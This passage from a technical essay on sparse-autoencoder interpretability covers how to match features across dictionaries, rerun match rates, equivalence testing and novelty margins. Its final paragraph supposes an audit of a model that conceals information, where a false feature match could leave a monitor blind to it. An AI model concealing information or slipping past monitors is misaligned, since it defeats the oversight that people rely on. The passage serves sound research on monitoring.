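Knockoffs could still be useful for matching. The researcher would use the firing strength of method A's feature as the outcome and method B's latents as the predictors. The procedure would select latents that each improve the prediction beyond what the other latents provide, which could show that B has split the feature into several parts. Near-duplicate latents would remain a problem, since each makes the other redundant.

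### With enough text, almost everything is significant

All these tests can reject the null hypothesis for features that hardly resemble each other. With a million independent inputs, the correlation between two unrelated features has a standard deviation of 0.001. The 5% threshold for the best of 24,576 candidates is about 0.005, as long as the latents fire often enough. A correlation of 0.01 would therefore be highly significant, although it explains only 0.01% of the variance.

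For example, suppose two latents each fire on 10,000 of the million inputs. They would share about 100 inputs by chance alone. With a correlation of 0.01, they share about 199, or 2% of each latent's firings. The test correctly detects that they are related, but a 2% overlap is far too small to call them the same feature.

Few latents in a real dictionary are completely unrelated. For example, latents for legal terms, formal language and long sentences tend to fire in the same documents. So with enough text, nearly every feature would have a statistically significant match, and the share of matched features would mostly reflect how much text the researcher used.

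All 204 pairs of vision and language models were significant at the 5% level, and most had a p-value of 0.002, the lowest that 500 shuffles allow. This was true of both CKA and neighbourhood overlap, even though the two measures led to different conclusions about whether models are converging. The measures differed in the size of their calibrated scores and in how those scores changed with capability.

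A stricter null model helps somewhat. Shuffling only among documents on the same topic removes matches due only to the topic, but smaller shared influences remain, and a larger sample will detect those too.

A significant result should therefore be reported with the size of the correlation and a confidence interval, both measured on documents not used in the search. To claim that two features are the same, the whole interval must lie above a similarity margin fixed in advance. For the two latents that share 199 inputs, the correlation would have an interval of roughly 0.007 to 0.013. More text would narrow that interval and lower the p-value further, but it would not make the latents more similar.

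## How often does a method find its own features again?

Suppose a researcher finds no match for method A's feature in one of method B's dictionaries. Method B may be unable to find the feature, or it may have missed it by chance on this run. To judge which is more likely, the researcher needs to know how often method B finds its own features again. The rerun match rate measures this as the share of a dictionary's latents that have a match in a second dictionary trained by the same method with a different random seed.

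The rerun match rate serves as a positive control, a test on a case where the features should match. If two runs of method B match on only 42% of their latents, then 58% of one run's latents would look "missing from method B" when compared with the other run. If 58% of method A's features also lack a match in B, that is no evidence that the two methods differ.

### The measured rates

Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs with 32,768 latents on the output of one MLP in Pythia-160M. The two runs used the same text in the same order and differed only in their starting weights. They then paired the latents of the two SAEs with the Hungarian algorithm, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7. By this rule, the two SAEs shared 42% of their latents. The 30% for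 Llama 3 8B comes from applying the same rule to SAEs with four times as many latents.

Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 small and, for each latent, looked for the best match in each of the other 95 SAEs. On average, a latent had a match with a decoder cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in about 75% of the other SAEs.

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*, reached a score of about 0.80 on Pythia-160M. The score, which they call a mean correlation coefficient, is the average absolute decoder cosine between latents paired by the Hungarian algorithm, not the share of latents that match. That share can be roughly bounded for one pair of SAEs, in which about 83% of the latents had a cosine above 0.58 with their partner. If that pair also averaged 0.80, the share above 0.7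 must be between about 48% and 83%. Song and colleagues chose the training settings that gave the highest consistency, so their score is what a tuned method can reach.

| Study | Model | What differs between the dictionaries | Width | Score and rule | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia-160M | Seed | 32,768 | Encoder and decoder pairings agree, both cosines at least 0.7 | 42% |
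| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B | Seed | 131,072 | Same | 30% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2 small | Seed | 16,384 | Best match, decoder cosine at least 0.7 | 75% |
| Peng and colleagues | Gemini embeddings | Seed | 512 | Maximum cardinality, decoder cosine at least 0.7 | 92% |
| Peng and colleagues | Gemini embeddings | Seed | 4,096 | Same | 87% |
| Peng and colleagues | Gemini embeddings | Seed | 32,768 | Same | 54% |
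| Song and colleagues | Pythia-160M | Seed | 16,384 | Hungarian, average decoder cosine | 0.80 |
| *Diminishing Returns* | Gemma 2 2B | 50 or 500 million training tokens | 16,384 or 65,536 | Same as Paulo and Belrose | 29% |
| Peng and colleagues | Gemini embeddings | Width | 4,096 against five larger | Maximum cardinality, a match in all five | 73% |
| Peng and colleagues | Gemini and Nemotron embeddings | Training text | 16,384 | Maximum cardinality, decoder cosine at least 0.7 | 26–59% |

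Only figures from the same study and matching rule are directly comparable. The 42% and 54% at a width of 32,768 are nearly comparable, but Paulo and Belrose also required the encoder directions to agree, which can only lower their rate. The 75% for GPT-2 small comes from a more lenient rule than the 42% and a dictionary half as wide. In the last three rows, something other than the seed changed, so they aren't match rates between reruns.

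### What raises and lowers the rate

Dictionary width has a large effect. Paulo and Belrose found that the shared fraction fell as they widened the dictionary. The rates from Peng and colleagues also fall with width, but their widest SAE in this comparison let twice as many latents fire at once, which lowers the rate too. Gerasimov and colleagues measured the effects of the number of latents that fire at once and of the SAE's architecture on GPT-2 small.

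| SAE type | Active latents per token | Variance explained | Latents that recur in at least 95% of runs | Latents that recur in at most 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with a sparsity penalty | 62 | 83% | 81% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 32 | 86% | 62% | 5% |
| TopK | 64 | 89% | 52% | 10% |
| TopK | 80 | 90% | 50% | 12% |
| JumpReLU, which learns a firing threshold for each latent | 93 | 90% | 60% | 4% |

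The ReLU SAE is by far the most repeatable, but it reconstructs the activations less accurately. Paulo and Belrose also found ReLU SAEs more stable than TopK. Song and colleagues found the reverse, with TopK among the most consistent of seven types. Their ReLU SAE had many latents that rarely fired, and the low cosines of these latents pulled down its average. The ranking of architectures therefore depends on training settings and on whether the study averages cosines or counts matches.

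More training makes features more likely to recur, up to a point. In Gerasimov and colleagues' main setting, the share of latents that almost never recur levelled off at about 8% by 10 billion tokens.

The amount of training data also matters, though the evidence is harder to interpret. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* compared SAEs trained on small samples with one trained on 500 million tokens. With 5 million tokens, matching by encoder and matching by decoder gave the same partner for 67% of latents, but only 2% of latents had both cosines above 0.7. With 50 million tokens, the figures were 83% and 29%. At both sample sizes, most latents had a consistent partner but did not closely resemble it.

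Even the 67% may be partly due to a shared starting point. The paper gives three example pairs, and in two of them the latent has the same index in both dictionaries (2782 with 2782, and 1507 with 1507). If the runs had started from independent random weights, the chance of a given pair having the same index would be at most 1 in 16,384. The dictionaries therefore probably started from the same weights, and latents with the same index can stay somewhat similar without having learned the same feature. One of these two pairs had an average cosine below 0.2, and its latents had different descriptions.

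The same problem can affect published collections of SAEs. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that every SAE in Gemma Scope, a public collection for the Gemma 2 models, started from the same random seed. Two SAEs from that collection may therefore agree more than independent runs would.

Duplicate latents can also inflate the rate. *Beyond SAEs* introduces a method that replaces the encoder with a separate optimisation for every input. Its matched decoder cosine averaged 0.84 across four models, compared with about 0.71 for six kinds of SAE. An early variant also scored 0.84 on the vision model CLIP, but about 9,300 of its 12,288 latents were near-copies of others. The final version scored 0.78 on CLIP, but it had almost no duplicates and had learned far more distinct directions.

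### Which features come back

Gerasimov and colleagues found two groups, with 52% of latents recurring in nearly every run and 10% in almost none. The average rate of 75% therefore does not mean that every latent recurs in three runs out of four.

Latents that almost always recur fired more often than those that almost never do, on an average of 0.44% of tokens compared with 0.18%. Song and colleagues found a similar pattern, with an average cosine between partners of 0.51 for their rarest latents and 0.96 for their most common. But Paulo and Belrose found a number of unmatched latents that fired more often than those with a match in every run.

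Latents that fail to recur can still be meaningful. One latent in Paulo and Belrose's study fired on abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations. Given that description, a language model could tell with 87% accuracy which texts activated it. The latent it was paired with in the other SAE had a cosine similarity to it of only 0.10 and fired on fragments of words. As a group, though, these unstable latents matter less to the model. Gerasimov and colleagues found that removing unstable latents harmed the reconstruction and the model's predictions less than removing a quarter as many stable ones.

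Gerasimov and colleagues claim that many unstable latents divide up a region common to all runs. They base this on the effective rank, which measures how many dimensions a set of directions spreads over. It was 59–65% of the available dimensions for unstable latents, compared with about 80% for stable ones. The main dimensions of one run's unstable latents also accounted for the unstable latents in other runs almost as well as for its own.

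In a small simulation, Gerasimov and colleagues built artificial activations from 100 known features in 32 dimensions. They gave 80 of the features their own directions and placed the other 20 in a single plane. SAEs trained from different seeds nearly always recovered the 80, but a latent for one of the 20 reappeared in only about a quarter of runs. The plane was more consistent across runs than the directions within it.

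In GPT-2 small, though, the shared region has an effective rank of 59–65%, or roughly 450–500 of the 768 dimensions, so a random direction would have about 60% of its squared length in it. Finding a shared region makes it plausible that an unmatched latent is a different way of dividing that region, but it can't establish this for any particular latent.

### Does the recovery principle reconcile the findings?

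Peng and colleagues are more optimistic about SAEs. They trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on two embedding models, Gemini and Nemotron, which turn a whole text into one vector. In the SAEs with 4,096 latents, 73% of the latents for Gemini and 69% for Nemotron had a match in every larger SAE.

They explain this with a theory in which each activation vector is a sum of a few features from a fixed list. Number the features from most to least common, and let pᵢ be the share of inputs that contain feature i. The recovery principle is a theorem which states that a well-trained dictionary of m latents recovers every feature for which

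pᵢ ≥ C · T(m), with T(m) = pₘ₊₁ + pₘ₊₂ + … .

T(m) is the combined frequency of all features outside the m most common, and C is a constant that doesn't depend on m. As the dictionary grows, T(m) shrinks and rarer features qualify, while the common ones stay.

Peng and colleagues explain intuitively why a small dictionary would learn real features instead of convenient mixtures. Suppose someone with a limited vocabulary often sees a tree beside a sidewalk and invents one word for the pair. To describe a tree alone, they would need a second word meaning "without the sidewalk". Separate words for "tree" and "sidewalk" use no more vocabulary and describe every case.

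The theorem guarantees much less than the experiments showed. If frequencies fall as 1/i², T(m) is roughly proportional to 1/m, and the guarantee covers the √(m/C) most common features. With C = 1, that is 64 features for a dictionary of 4,096 latents and 362 for one of 131,072. The number rises, but the guaranteed share falls from 1.6% to 0.3%. The theorem supports the direction of the result, but the figure of about 70% comes from the experiments.

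The principle fits much of the evidence on seeds. Under it, two runs should both recover the common features but differ on the rare ones, and a wider dictionary should contain a larger share of rare ones. In the three largest SAEs that Peng and colleagues could test for persistence, a randomly chosen persistent latent was more common than a randomly chosen non-persistent one 80–92% of the time. Their reruns also remove most of the apparent conflict with Paulo and Belrose. At 32,768 latents, only 54% recurred with a new seed, while the figure of about 70% is for much smaller dictionaries, where reruns agree well.

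Frequency alone doesn't explain how often a method finds its features again. The ReLU and TopK SAEs for GPT-2 small had the same width and were trained on activations from the same model, yet 0.3% of latents were unstable in the ReLU SAEs and 10% in the TopK SAEs. In the simulation with 100 features, the 20 in the plane were hard to recover because of their geometry. The theorem excludes such cases by assuming that different small sets of features always give clearly different activations.

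The smallest dictionary, with 512 latents, is another exception. With a new seed, 92% of its latents recurred, but only 59% persisted in every larger SAE, compared with 73% for the 4,096-latent dictionary. Peng and colleagues suggest that latents in small SAEs are often mixtures of correlated features. One latent in a 4,096-latent SAE fired on the verb "transform", on electrical transformers and on the *Transformers* films. The largest SAE has separate latents for these. A mixture like this can recur in every run at one width, so a high match rate between runs isn't evidence that the latents are the model's basic units.

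A method can find the same features on every rerun with the same data and still depend heavily on that data. Principal component analysis has no random seed, so repeating it on the same text would give a match rate of 100%. But when Peng and colleagues changed the training text, usually none of the principal components matched, and never more than 15% did, while SAEs shared 26–59% of their latents. Paulo and Belrose, and Gerasimov and colleagues, kept the order of the training data fixed, so their rates include only the effect of the starting weights and may be too high for runs that also differ in their data.

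### Comparing two methods

To compare methods A and B, a researcher needs three rates: A to B, A to a rerun of A, and B to a rerun of B. All three must use the same score, rule, threshold and training text. The table uses invented numbers to show how the same A-to-B rate can support different conclusions.

| A to B | A to A | B to B | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 42% | 41% | The methods differ about as much as two runs of either one. |
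| 40% | 90% | 90% | Each method reliably finds features that the other usually doesn't. |
| 40% | 42% | 90% | Most of A's unmatched features may be peculiar to one run of A. |
| 40% | 90% | 42% | B may be missing many of A's features by luck, so it needs more runs. |

The A-to-B rate can be higher than the B-to-B rate, so an A-to-B rate of 40% and a B-to-B rate of 42% don't mean that A had 95% of the possible matches. At least 73% of the latents in the 4,096-latent Gemini SAE had a match in the 32,768-latent SAE, although only 54% of the larger SAE's latents had a match in its own rerun. The smaller SAE had mostly learned features that the larger one learns easily.

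If method A specialises in rare features, the overall B-to-B match rate can make B look more reliable than it is for such features. A fairer control is the rerun match rate for only the B latents that fire about as often as A's features.

### Pooling several runs

Song and colleagues found that two or three runs give a stable estimate of average consistency. A claim that method B can't find a particular feature needs more runs. The natural approach is to train B several times and search all the resulting dictionaries for the feature.

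If each run independently finds a feature with probability 0.4, five runs will all miss it with probability 0.6⁵, or about 8%. That error rate may be acceptable for a single feature chosen in advance. But out of 1,000 such features, about 78 would be missing from all five runs, and a researcher who reported the unmatched features as new would make about 78 false claims.

In practice nobody knows a given feature's probability of recurring, and using the average rerun match rate instead can be badly misleading. Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs. If every latent had a 42% chance of recurring in each run, only about 1% would have no match in the other eight, but about 35% had none. The 42% and 35% figures would fit together if 35% of latents practically never recur and the other 65% recur in about 65% of runs, because the average match rate would then be 0.65 × 0.65, or about 42%.

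The same thing happens with the higher average of 75% for GPT-2 small. If every latent recurred in 75% of runs, five further runs would all miss a given latent about once in 1,000 times. But about 10% of latents recur in at most 5% of runs, and all five runs would miss at least 77% of those. At least 7 or 8 latents in 100 would therefore look absent, even though the same method had found them before.

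A safer approach is to calculate an upper limit on the probability that a run finds the feature. If n runs all miss it, the 95% upper limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

| Runs of B, all without a match | Chance of this if each run finds the feature with probability 0.4 | Highest probability not ruled out |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 95% |
| 3 | 22% | 63% |
| 5 | 8% | 45% |
| 10 | 0.6% | 26% |
| 20 | 0.004% | 14% |
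| 59 | practically 0 | 5% |

If method B misses the feature in all of five runs, it might still find it in almost half of future runs. Ten misses in ten runs support the claim that B usually doesn't find the feature, and about 59 misses in as many runs are needed to claim that it almost never does. These limits apply to one feature chosen before the search and assume that the runs are independent, with different starting weights and preferably different data orders.

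Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the latents of several SAEs to build one dictionary, removing near-duplicates and keeping the 16,384 latents that recurred most often. After brief further training, this dictionary reconstructed the activations almost as well as an ordinary one. It would be a good reference for confirming matches but a poor one for claiming that a feature is missing, because it leaves out the features that method B finds only occasionally.

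In the running example, the dictionary of 24,576 latents comes from a single run, since Bloom released one SAE per layer. Another run might contain a much closer match than the best one found, which has a cosine of 0.35. A researcher could train four more SAEs with the same settings and search all five. Searching all five would raise the 5% cut-off for random directions only from 0.17 to 0.18. If one of the new SAEs had a latent with a cosine of 0.9, the feature would no longer be a candidate for novelty. If the best cosine stayed near 0.35 in all five, the 45% limit in the table would apply to close matches.

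## When is an unmatched feature a new one?

A feature without a match may still have a counterpart that the test missed, however many times a researcher reruns method B. A strict threshold reduces false matches but makes missed counterparts more likely, so counting every feature below it as new leads to false claims of novelty.

Suppose method A finds 1,000 features and method B also finds 800 of them. The other 200 are new. The matching threshold is so strict that false matches are negligible.

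| Power of the test for a match | Shared features without a match | New features without a match | Share of "new" features that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 320 | 200 | 320 of 520 (62%) |
| 80% | 160 | 200 | 160 of 360 (44%) |
| 95% | 40 | 200 | 40 of 240 (17%) |

At 60% power, most of the features the researcher calls new are ones that method B also found. The share wrongly called new also depends on how many features really are new. If only 50 of the 1,000 were new, about half of the unmatched features would be wrongly called new even at 95% power.

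### How a larger search moves both errors

Searching more candidates has opposite effects depending on whether the researcher adjusts the threshold. Suppose the scores of unrelated latents have a mean of 0 and the score of a shared feature's counterpart has a mean of 5.5, both with a standard deviation of 1. A calibrated threshold keeps the risk of any false match in the whole search at 5%.

| Candidates | Threshold | New features that get a false match | Shared features left unmatched |
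|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | Fixed at 4.6 | 0.2% | 18% |
| 24,576 | Fixed at 4.6 | 5% | 17% |
| 1 million | Fixed at 4.6 | 88% | 2% |
| 1,000 | Calibrated, 3.9 | 5% | 5% |
| 24,576 | Calibrated, 4.6 | 5% | 17% |
| 1 million | Calibrated, 5.3 | 5% | 41% |

With a fixed threshold, a larger search produces more false matches and less false novelty. False novelty is only 2% in the third row because most of the features whose real counterpart scored too low matched an unrelated latent instead. With a calibrated threshold, false matches stay at 5% and false novelty rises as the search grows.

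The table assumes that even the smallest candidate set contains every counterpart. If the set of 1,000 contained counterparts for only 60% of the shared features, about 41% of the shared features would go unmatched, compared with 17% when searching the full dictionary. A larger search is therefore worth the stricter threshold when it adds real counterparts. For decoder cosines in 768 dimensions, the calibrated threshold rises only from 0.14 with 1,000 candidates to 0.19 with 1 million.

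### The solution from drug testing

Drug regulators had a similar problem. The maker of a generic drug has to show that the drug delivers about as much of the active substance to the blood as the original does. For years, the usual method was to test for a difference between the two. The drugs counted as equivalent if the difference was not significant and the test had an estimated power of at least 80% to detect a difference large enough to matter.

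Schuirmann (1987), in *A Comparison of the Two One-Sided Tests Procedure and the Power Approach*, argued that this tests the wrong hypothesis. The null hypothesis should be that the drugs differ by at least some margin θ, so that the data have to establish equivalence. Let D be the observed difference and SE its standard error. The researcher concludes that the drugs are equivalent only if

(D + θ)/SE ≥ t and (θ − D)/SE ≥ t,

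where t is the usual 5% cut-off for a one-sided test. The first condition rules out a difference below −θ, and the second rules out one above θ. Together they amount to requiring that the 90% confidence interval for the difference lie entirely between −θ and θ.

In Schuirmann's example, the margin is 20 units and the study is small enough that t is 1.81. The two methods give opposite answers for the same observed difference.

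| Observed difference | Standard error | Older method | Two one-sided tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | Equivalent | Equivalence not shown |
| 10 | 2 | Equivalence not shown | Equivalent |

The older method finds equivalence in the imprecise study but not in the precise one, because a precise study detects even a harmless difference. It also poorly controls the error that matters, which is declaring inequivalent drugs equivalent. The risk of that error could reach 6% in a small study and 12% in a larger one, and it approaches 20% as studies grow. The two one-sided tests keep it at or below 5%.

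A researcher who calls a feature new because "no match was significant, and the test had 80% power" is using the older method, which has the same defect here. With enough text, nearly every feature correlates significantly with some latent, so almost no feature could count as new.

### Three verdicts instead of two

To apply the remedy to features, the researcher first fixes a similarity margin. Each candidate has a true similarity to the feature, which is the score it would get on unlimited text, and the data give a confidence interval for it. There are three possible verdicts:

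- **Match:** the lower confidence bound for at least one candidate is above the margin.
- **New:** the upper confidence bound for every candidate is below the margin.
- **Undetermined:** neither condition holds.

Most of the 320 features in the opening example would move from "new" to "undetermined", because the researcher does not know whether they are new.

The researcher can test for a match and for novelty on the same data without making either test stricter to allow for the other. The similarity of the closest candidate is either above the margin or not, so only one of the two claims can be false. *Three-sided hypothesis testing* (Goeman, Solari and Stijnen, 2010) uses this reasoning, called the partitioning principle, to test in a single clinical trial whether a treatment is worse than, equivalent to or better than another. According to the *TST Tutorial*, a guide to the method, the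 combined procedure has the same power to show equivalence as the two one-sided tests alone.

For scores based on firing patterns, the bounds can come from a bootstrap. The researcher draws a new sample of the same size from the original documents, with replacement, recalculates the scores, and repeats this many times to see how much they vary. Suvorikova and colleagues tested such intervals for their transport fractions and costs on artificial data where the true values were known. Intervals meant to contain the true value 95% of the time did so 94.5–95.5% of the time. But when a few rare documents had a large effect on the estimates, the intervals contained the true value well under 95% of the time. Rare features are often the ones researchers want to call new, so their bounds need the most caution.

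A bootstrap over documents also leaves out the variation between training runs. When Suvorikova and colleagues compared how strongly five small SAEs disagreed on two topics, the standard error due to the random seed was about twice that due to the choice of documents. The bounds therefore support a claim only about the trained dictionaries that were searched, and a claim about method B in general also depends on how many training runs failed to find the feature.

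### Why the search needs no correction for one novelty claim

Each of the 24,576 upper bounds can be an ordinary one-sided 95% bound. If the novelty claim is false, at least one latent has a true similarity at or above the margin, and that latent's upper bound falls below the margin at most 5% of the time. A false claim also requires the other 24,575 bounds to fall below the margin, which can only make the error rarer.

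The two one-sided tests for drugs form what statisticians call an intersection-union test, because both have to succeed. In Berger and Senn (2014), *Roger Berger on Stephen Senn’s “Blood Simple” with a response by Senn*, Berger contrasts it with the union-intersection test, in which individual tests at 5% give an overall error above 5%, so each one has to be stricter. The search for a match is a union-intersection test, because any one of thousands of candidates can produce a false match.

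A researcher can therefore widen the search for matches by adding layers, seeds, MLP neurons or a second similarity score without raising the risk of a false novelty claim, as long as every candidate has to stay below the margin on every score. The p-value for the claim is the largest of the individual p-values.

### Why the power is low

The drawback is that one uncertain candidate can block the claim. Suppose no latent is related to the feature. With a single candidate, the margin has to be 2.5 standard errors above zero for an 80% chance of showing novelty. With 24,576 independent candidates, the highest score reaches about four standard errors by chance, so the margin has to be 5.9 standard errors. Reaching the same power therefore takes almost six times as much text.

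Related latents are a bigger obstacle. If ten latents each have a true similarity three standard errors below the margin, each has a 91% chance of passing. If their errors are independent, all ten pass only 40% of the time, and 50 such latents all pass only 1% of the time.

Rare features have wide bounds to begin with. If a feature fires in 20 documents and a latent fires in ten of them, the estimated overlap is 50%, but the upper bound is 70%. The only real solution is to collect more documents that contain the feature.

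Looking for a more lenient test is risky. Schuirmann describes a more powerful procedure whose p-value is the difference between the p-values of the two one-sided tests. A study with p-values of 0.44 and 0.40 establishes neither condition, yet its p-value under this procedure is 0.04, low enough to conclude that the drugs are equivalent. When the data are that weak, the appropriate verdict is "undetermined".

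### Many novelty claims

No correction is needed when the researcher tests one feature chosen in advance. But if the researcher tests all 1,000 features in the opening example at 5% each, up to 40 of the 800 shared ones could pass as new. If the test also detects half of the 200 new features, up to 40 of 140 novelty claims (29%) would be false. These figures assume the worst case, in which every shared feature has a counterpart right at the margin. Most counterparts are probably well above it, which would make errors rarer.

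A Bonferroni correction for 1,000 features requires each upper bound to hold with 99.995% confidence, which puts it 3.9 standard errors above the estimate instead of 1.6. The researcher can also apply the Benjamini–Hochberg method to the 1,000 p-values, using each feature's largest p-value over all candidates.

### The running example at several margins

In the running example, the highest cosine between method A's feature and the 24,576 latents is 0.35. If both directions are fixed, the cosines have no sampling error and the upper bound is 0.35. More realistically, method A estimated its direction from a sample of text. Suppose resampling the text gives each cosine a standard error of 0.02.

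The upper bound for the closest latent is then 0.35 + 1.645 × 0.02 = 0.38, and the upper bounds for all other latents are smaller. The lower bound is 0.35 − 4.6 × 0.02 = 0.26, with a larger multiplier to correct for the researcher picking the closest of 24,576 candidates.

| Margin | Verdict |
|---|---|
| 0.7 | New |
| 0.5 | New |
| 0.4 | New |
| 0.3 | Undetermined |
| 0.2 | Match |

If the researcher estimated the direction again from fresh text and the same latent again scored 0.35, the score would need no correction for the search. The lower bound would rise to 0.32, and the verdict at a margin of 0.3 would change to a match.

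A match at 0.2 means little more than that the similarity is above the chance level of 0.17. If both methods place their directions in the same 50 dimensions, unrelated latents can reach a similarity of 0.59, so even a margin of 0.5 would not separate them from related ones. A useful margin has to be above the chance level for the dictionaries being compared.

"New" in the table means that no single latent in this one dictionary has a direction sufficiently similar to that of method A's feature. A latent could still fire on the same inputs as the feature while writing a different direction. To rule that out, the researcher would also need an upper bound on every latent's activation correlation with the feature.

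### How to choose the margin

For drugs, Schuirmann says that experts in medicine and biopharmaceutics should choose the margin, not the statistician. A common choice was 20% of the original drug's average. Interpretability researchers have no agreed equivalent, but they can base a margin on evidence in three ways.

Reruns show how closely method B reproduces its own features. The researcher takes latents that recur in nearly every run, records their similarity to their counterparts, and sets the margin at the value that 95% of those similarities exceed. This procedure is partly circular, since deciding which latents recur already requires a threshold, and it works best when the scores form two well-separated clusters. The margin may also be too high for comparing different methods, because two runs of method B share its quirks. Method A might represent the same feature with a systematically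 lower cosine, and the researcher would then wrongly count it as new.

The margin can be interpreted in terms of causal effects. The arithmetic behind Li's ablation tests implies that a latent can reproduce at most (cρ)² of a feature's squared contribution to the activations, where c is the decoder cosine and ρ the co-activation. Even if the latent always fires in perfect proportion to the feature, a cosine of 0.7 limits it to 49% of the contribution, and reaching 75% requires a cosine of 0.87. The best latent in the running example could account for at most 12%, which is a better reason to call the feature new than the low cosine alone. Later layers may amplify what the latent leaves out or make no use of it, so an ablation test on the model's output is still worth running where possible.

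These figures also suggest using two margins. A researcher might require 0.87 for a match and an upper bound below 0.5 for novelty, and call anything clearly between the two "related". *Three-Sided Testing to Establish Practical Significance* describes the same approach for effect sizes in psychology, where a result can be significantly below, within or above a range fixed in advance.

The third way is to plant features with known directions and measure how similar their learned versions are to each other. Suppose two SAEs each learn a planted feature imperfectly, so that each latent has a cosine of 0.8 with the true direction. If their errors are unrelated, the latents have a cosine of only about 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 with each other. With a margin of 0.7, the feature would count as new in each SAE relative to the other. To reach 0.7, each latent would need a cosine of about 0.84 with the true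 direction.

### Measuring both errors on planted features

*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) provides artificial data on a suitable scale. Its standard model has 16,384 known features in 768 dimensions, the same number of dimensions as GPT-2 small. On average, 34 features are active at a time. The most common feature is active on 40% of inputs and the rarest on 0.05%. The features are correlated, and 10,880 of them form hierarchies, in which a feature such as "golden retriever" can be active only when "dog" is. Every input comes with a record of which features were active.

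Such data could measure both error rates of a matching rule:

1. Choose 200 features and leave them out of the data for method B but not for method A, so that they are certain to be new.
2. Train a dictionary with each method.
3. Use the record of active features to label each latent with the feature it tracks, or as a mixture if it tracks none well.
4. Hide the labels and run the matching rule on the two dictionaries.
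5. Among A's latents for features that B's dictionary lacks, count those that the rule matches. Their share is the false match rate.
6. Among A's latents for features that B's dictionary has, count those that the rule calls new. Their share is the false novelty rate.

Repeating the last three steps with different margins would show which ones keep both errors acceptably low. Even when B has a latent's feature, a rule can match that latent to the wrong latent in B, so it makes sense to count those errors separately.

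Chanin and Garriga-Alonso scored each SAE against the benchmark's true features, by the average cosine similarity of pairs matched with the Hungarian algorithm and by how well each latent detects its best-matching feature. They did not match SAEs with each other, so their results give neither error rate.

The results show that labelling the latents would be difficult. The best type of SAE reached an average F1 of about 0.88, compared with 0.97 for supervised probes on the 4,096 most common features. The recommended SAEs have only 4,096 latents for 16,384 features, which makes them more likely to merge several features into one latent. Anyone studying matching rules would have to decide whether two latents with partly overlapping mixtures of features count as a match.

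The artificial data are also easier than a real network because the feature directions, which start out random and are then pushed apart, hardly crowd together. In a real model with crowded directions, chance would produce better matches, so a false match rate measured on this benchmark would be too low. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso describe the benchmark as a lower-bound test for SAEs, meaning that an SAE that fails under such favourable conditions is unlikely to work on a real model. A matching rule that fails on the benchmark is likewise unlikely to work on a real model.

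### Combinations of latents

So far, each candidate match has been a single latent, so a feature that method B splits across several latents could count as new. But if any combination of latents can count as a match, no feature can be new, because a dictionary of 24,576 latents normally spans all 768 dimensions, and some weighted sum of at most 768 latents then reproduces any direction exactly. Ruling out negative weights doesn't prevent this when the latents' directions spread out on all sides, since positive weights are then enough.

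A novelty claim therefore has to state how many latents may be combined. If that number is too large, unrelated latents can match the feature by chance. By the earlier calculation, a weighted sum of ten unrelated latents can reach a cosine of about 0.4 with a feature, and a sum of 60 can reach 0.7 or more. SAEs often use between 32 and 128 latents on each token, so allowing as many latents as the SAE uses on a token makes chance matches too easy.

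A search for the best combination of latents can mislead by using accidental overlaps between directions, as Matching Pursuit SAEs did in the benchmark. They choose their latents with a version of the greedy procedure that Klotz and colleagues used to build groups. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that these SAEs reconstructed the activations better than any other type but were poor at recovering the true features. With fewer dimensions, and so more overlap between features, their reconstruction improved but their recovery of features got worse.

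The search still has to include small groups of latents, because two latents that each have a low cosine with the feature can match it well together. In the running example, suppose two latents each have a cosine of 0.35 with the feature, and their components perpendicular to it are opposite. In coordinates where the feature is (1, 0), they are (0.35, 0.94) and (0.35, −0.94). Their sum is (0.70, 0), which points in the same direction as the feature.

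The dictionary has about 302 million pairs of latents, few enough to check them all. It has about 2.5 trillion groups of three, so a researcher would normally use a greedy search, which can miss the best group. Missing it doesn't matter for claiming a match, because any good group is enough. Claiming that a feature is new requires an upper bound on how well any group matches it, including groups the search never examined.

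A weighted sum of latent directions reproduces the feature on actual text only if the latents fire together in the right proportions. The parts of a split feature instead have similar directions and fire on different inputs. The researcher can test for both cases by predicting the feature's contribution to the activations from the contributions of a few latents, fitting the weights on one set of documents and measuring the error on another.

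A paper could then report, for example, that "no group of up to three latents accounts for more than half of this feature's contribution". Raising the limit from one to three makes the claim stronger. Stating the limit lets readers who would choose a different one see which claim the evidence supports.

### What each error costs

A 5% limit on each error controls the rates of false matches and false claims of novelty without considering how much harm each does. Lindley (1998), in *Decision Analysis and Bioequivalence Trials*, argues that declaring two drugs equivalent is a decision as well as an inference, so it should depend on the losses from each mistake. In the simple trial he analyses, this approach gives a seriously different answer from the usual significance tests.

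For features, the rule would be to treat a feature as new if

probability that it is new > N / (N + M),

where N is the cost of false novelty and M is the cost of missing a new feature. The probability can't come from a p-value. It requires an estimate of how many features are new to begin with, as in the opening example, where an unmatched feature is new with a probability of 38% at 60% power and 83% at 95% power.

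In exploratory work, wrongly calling a feature new usually does little harm. Peng and colleagues recommend SAEs for tasks such as finding which concepts predict how many people click on a headline. A researcher can test such a hypothesis on new headlines, and it doesn't matter much whether another method already had a latent for the concept. If checking a feature takes an hour and missing a new one is as bad as losing 20 hours, then under the rule any feature with more than a 5% chance of being new is worth checking. Both lists of unmatched features are well above that threshold.

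Errors have different consequences in a published claim that a method finds features others miss, because other researchers may adopt the method or build on the claim. If a false claim of novelty is nine times as harmful as a missed discovery, the probability that the feature is new has to exceed 90%, and an unmatched feature falls short of that even at 95% power.

In a safety audit, which error is more dangerous depends on what the auditor would do next. Suppose an auditor uses method A to find a feature that is active when a model conceals information, and an existing monitor watches latents from method B. If the auditor wrongly matched the feature to one of those latents, they would assume the monitor already covers it, and the concealment could go unnoticed. Wrongly calling the feature new would only lead to a redundant monitor. The auditor should therefore demand strong evidence for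 a match and treat an undetermined feature as not covered.

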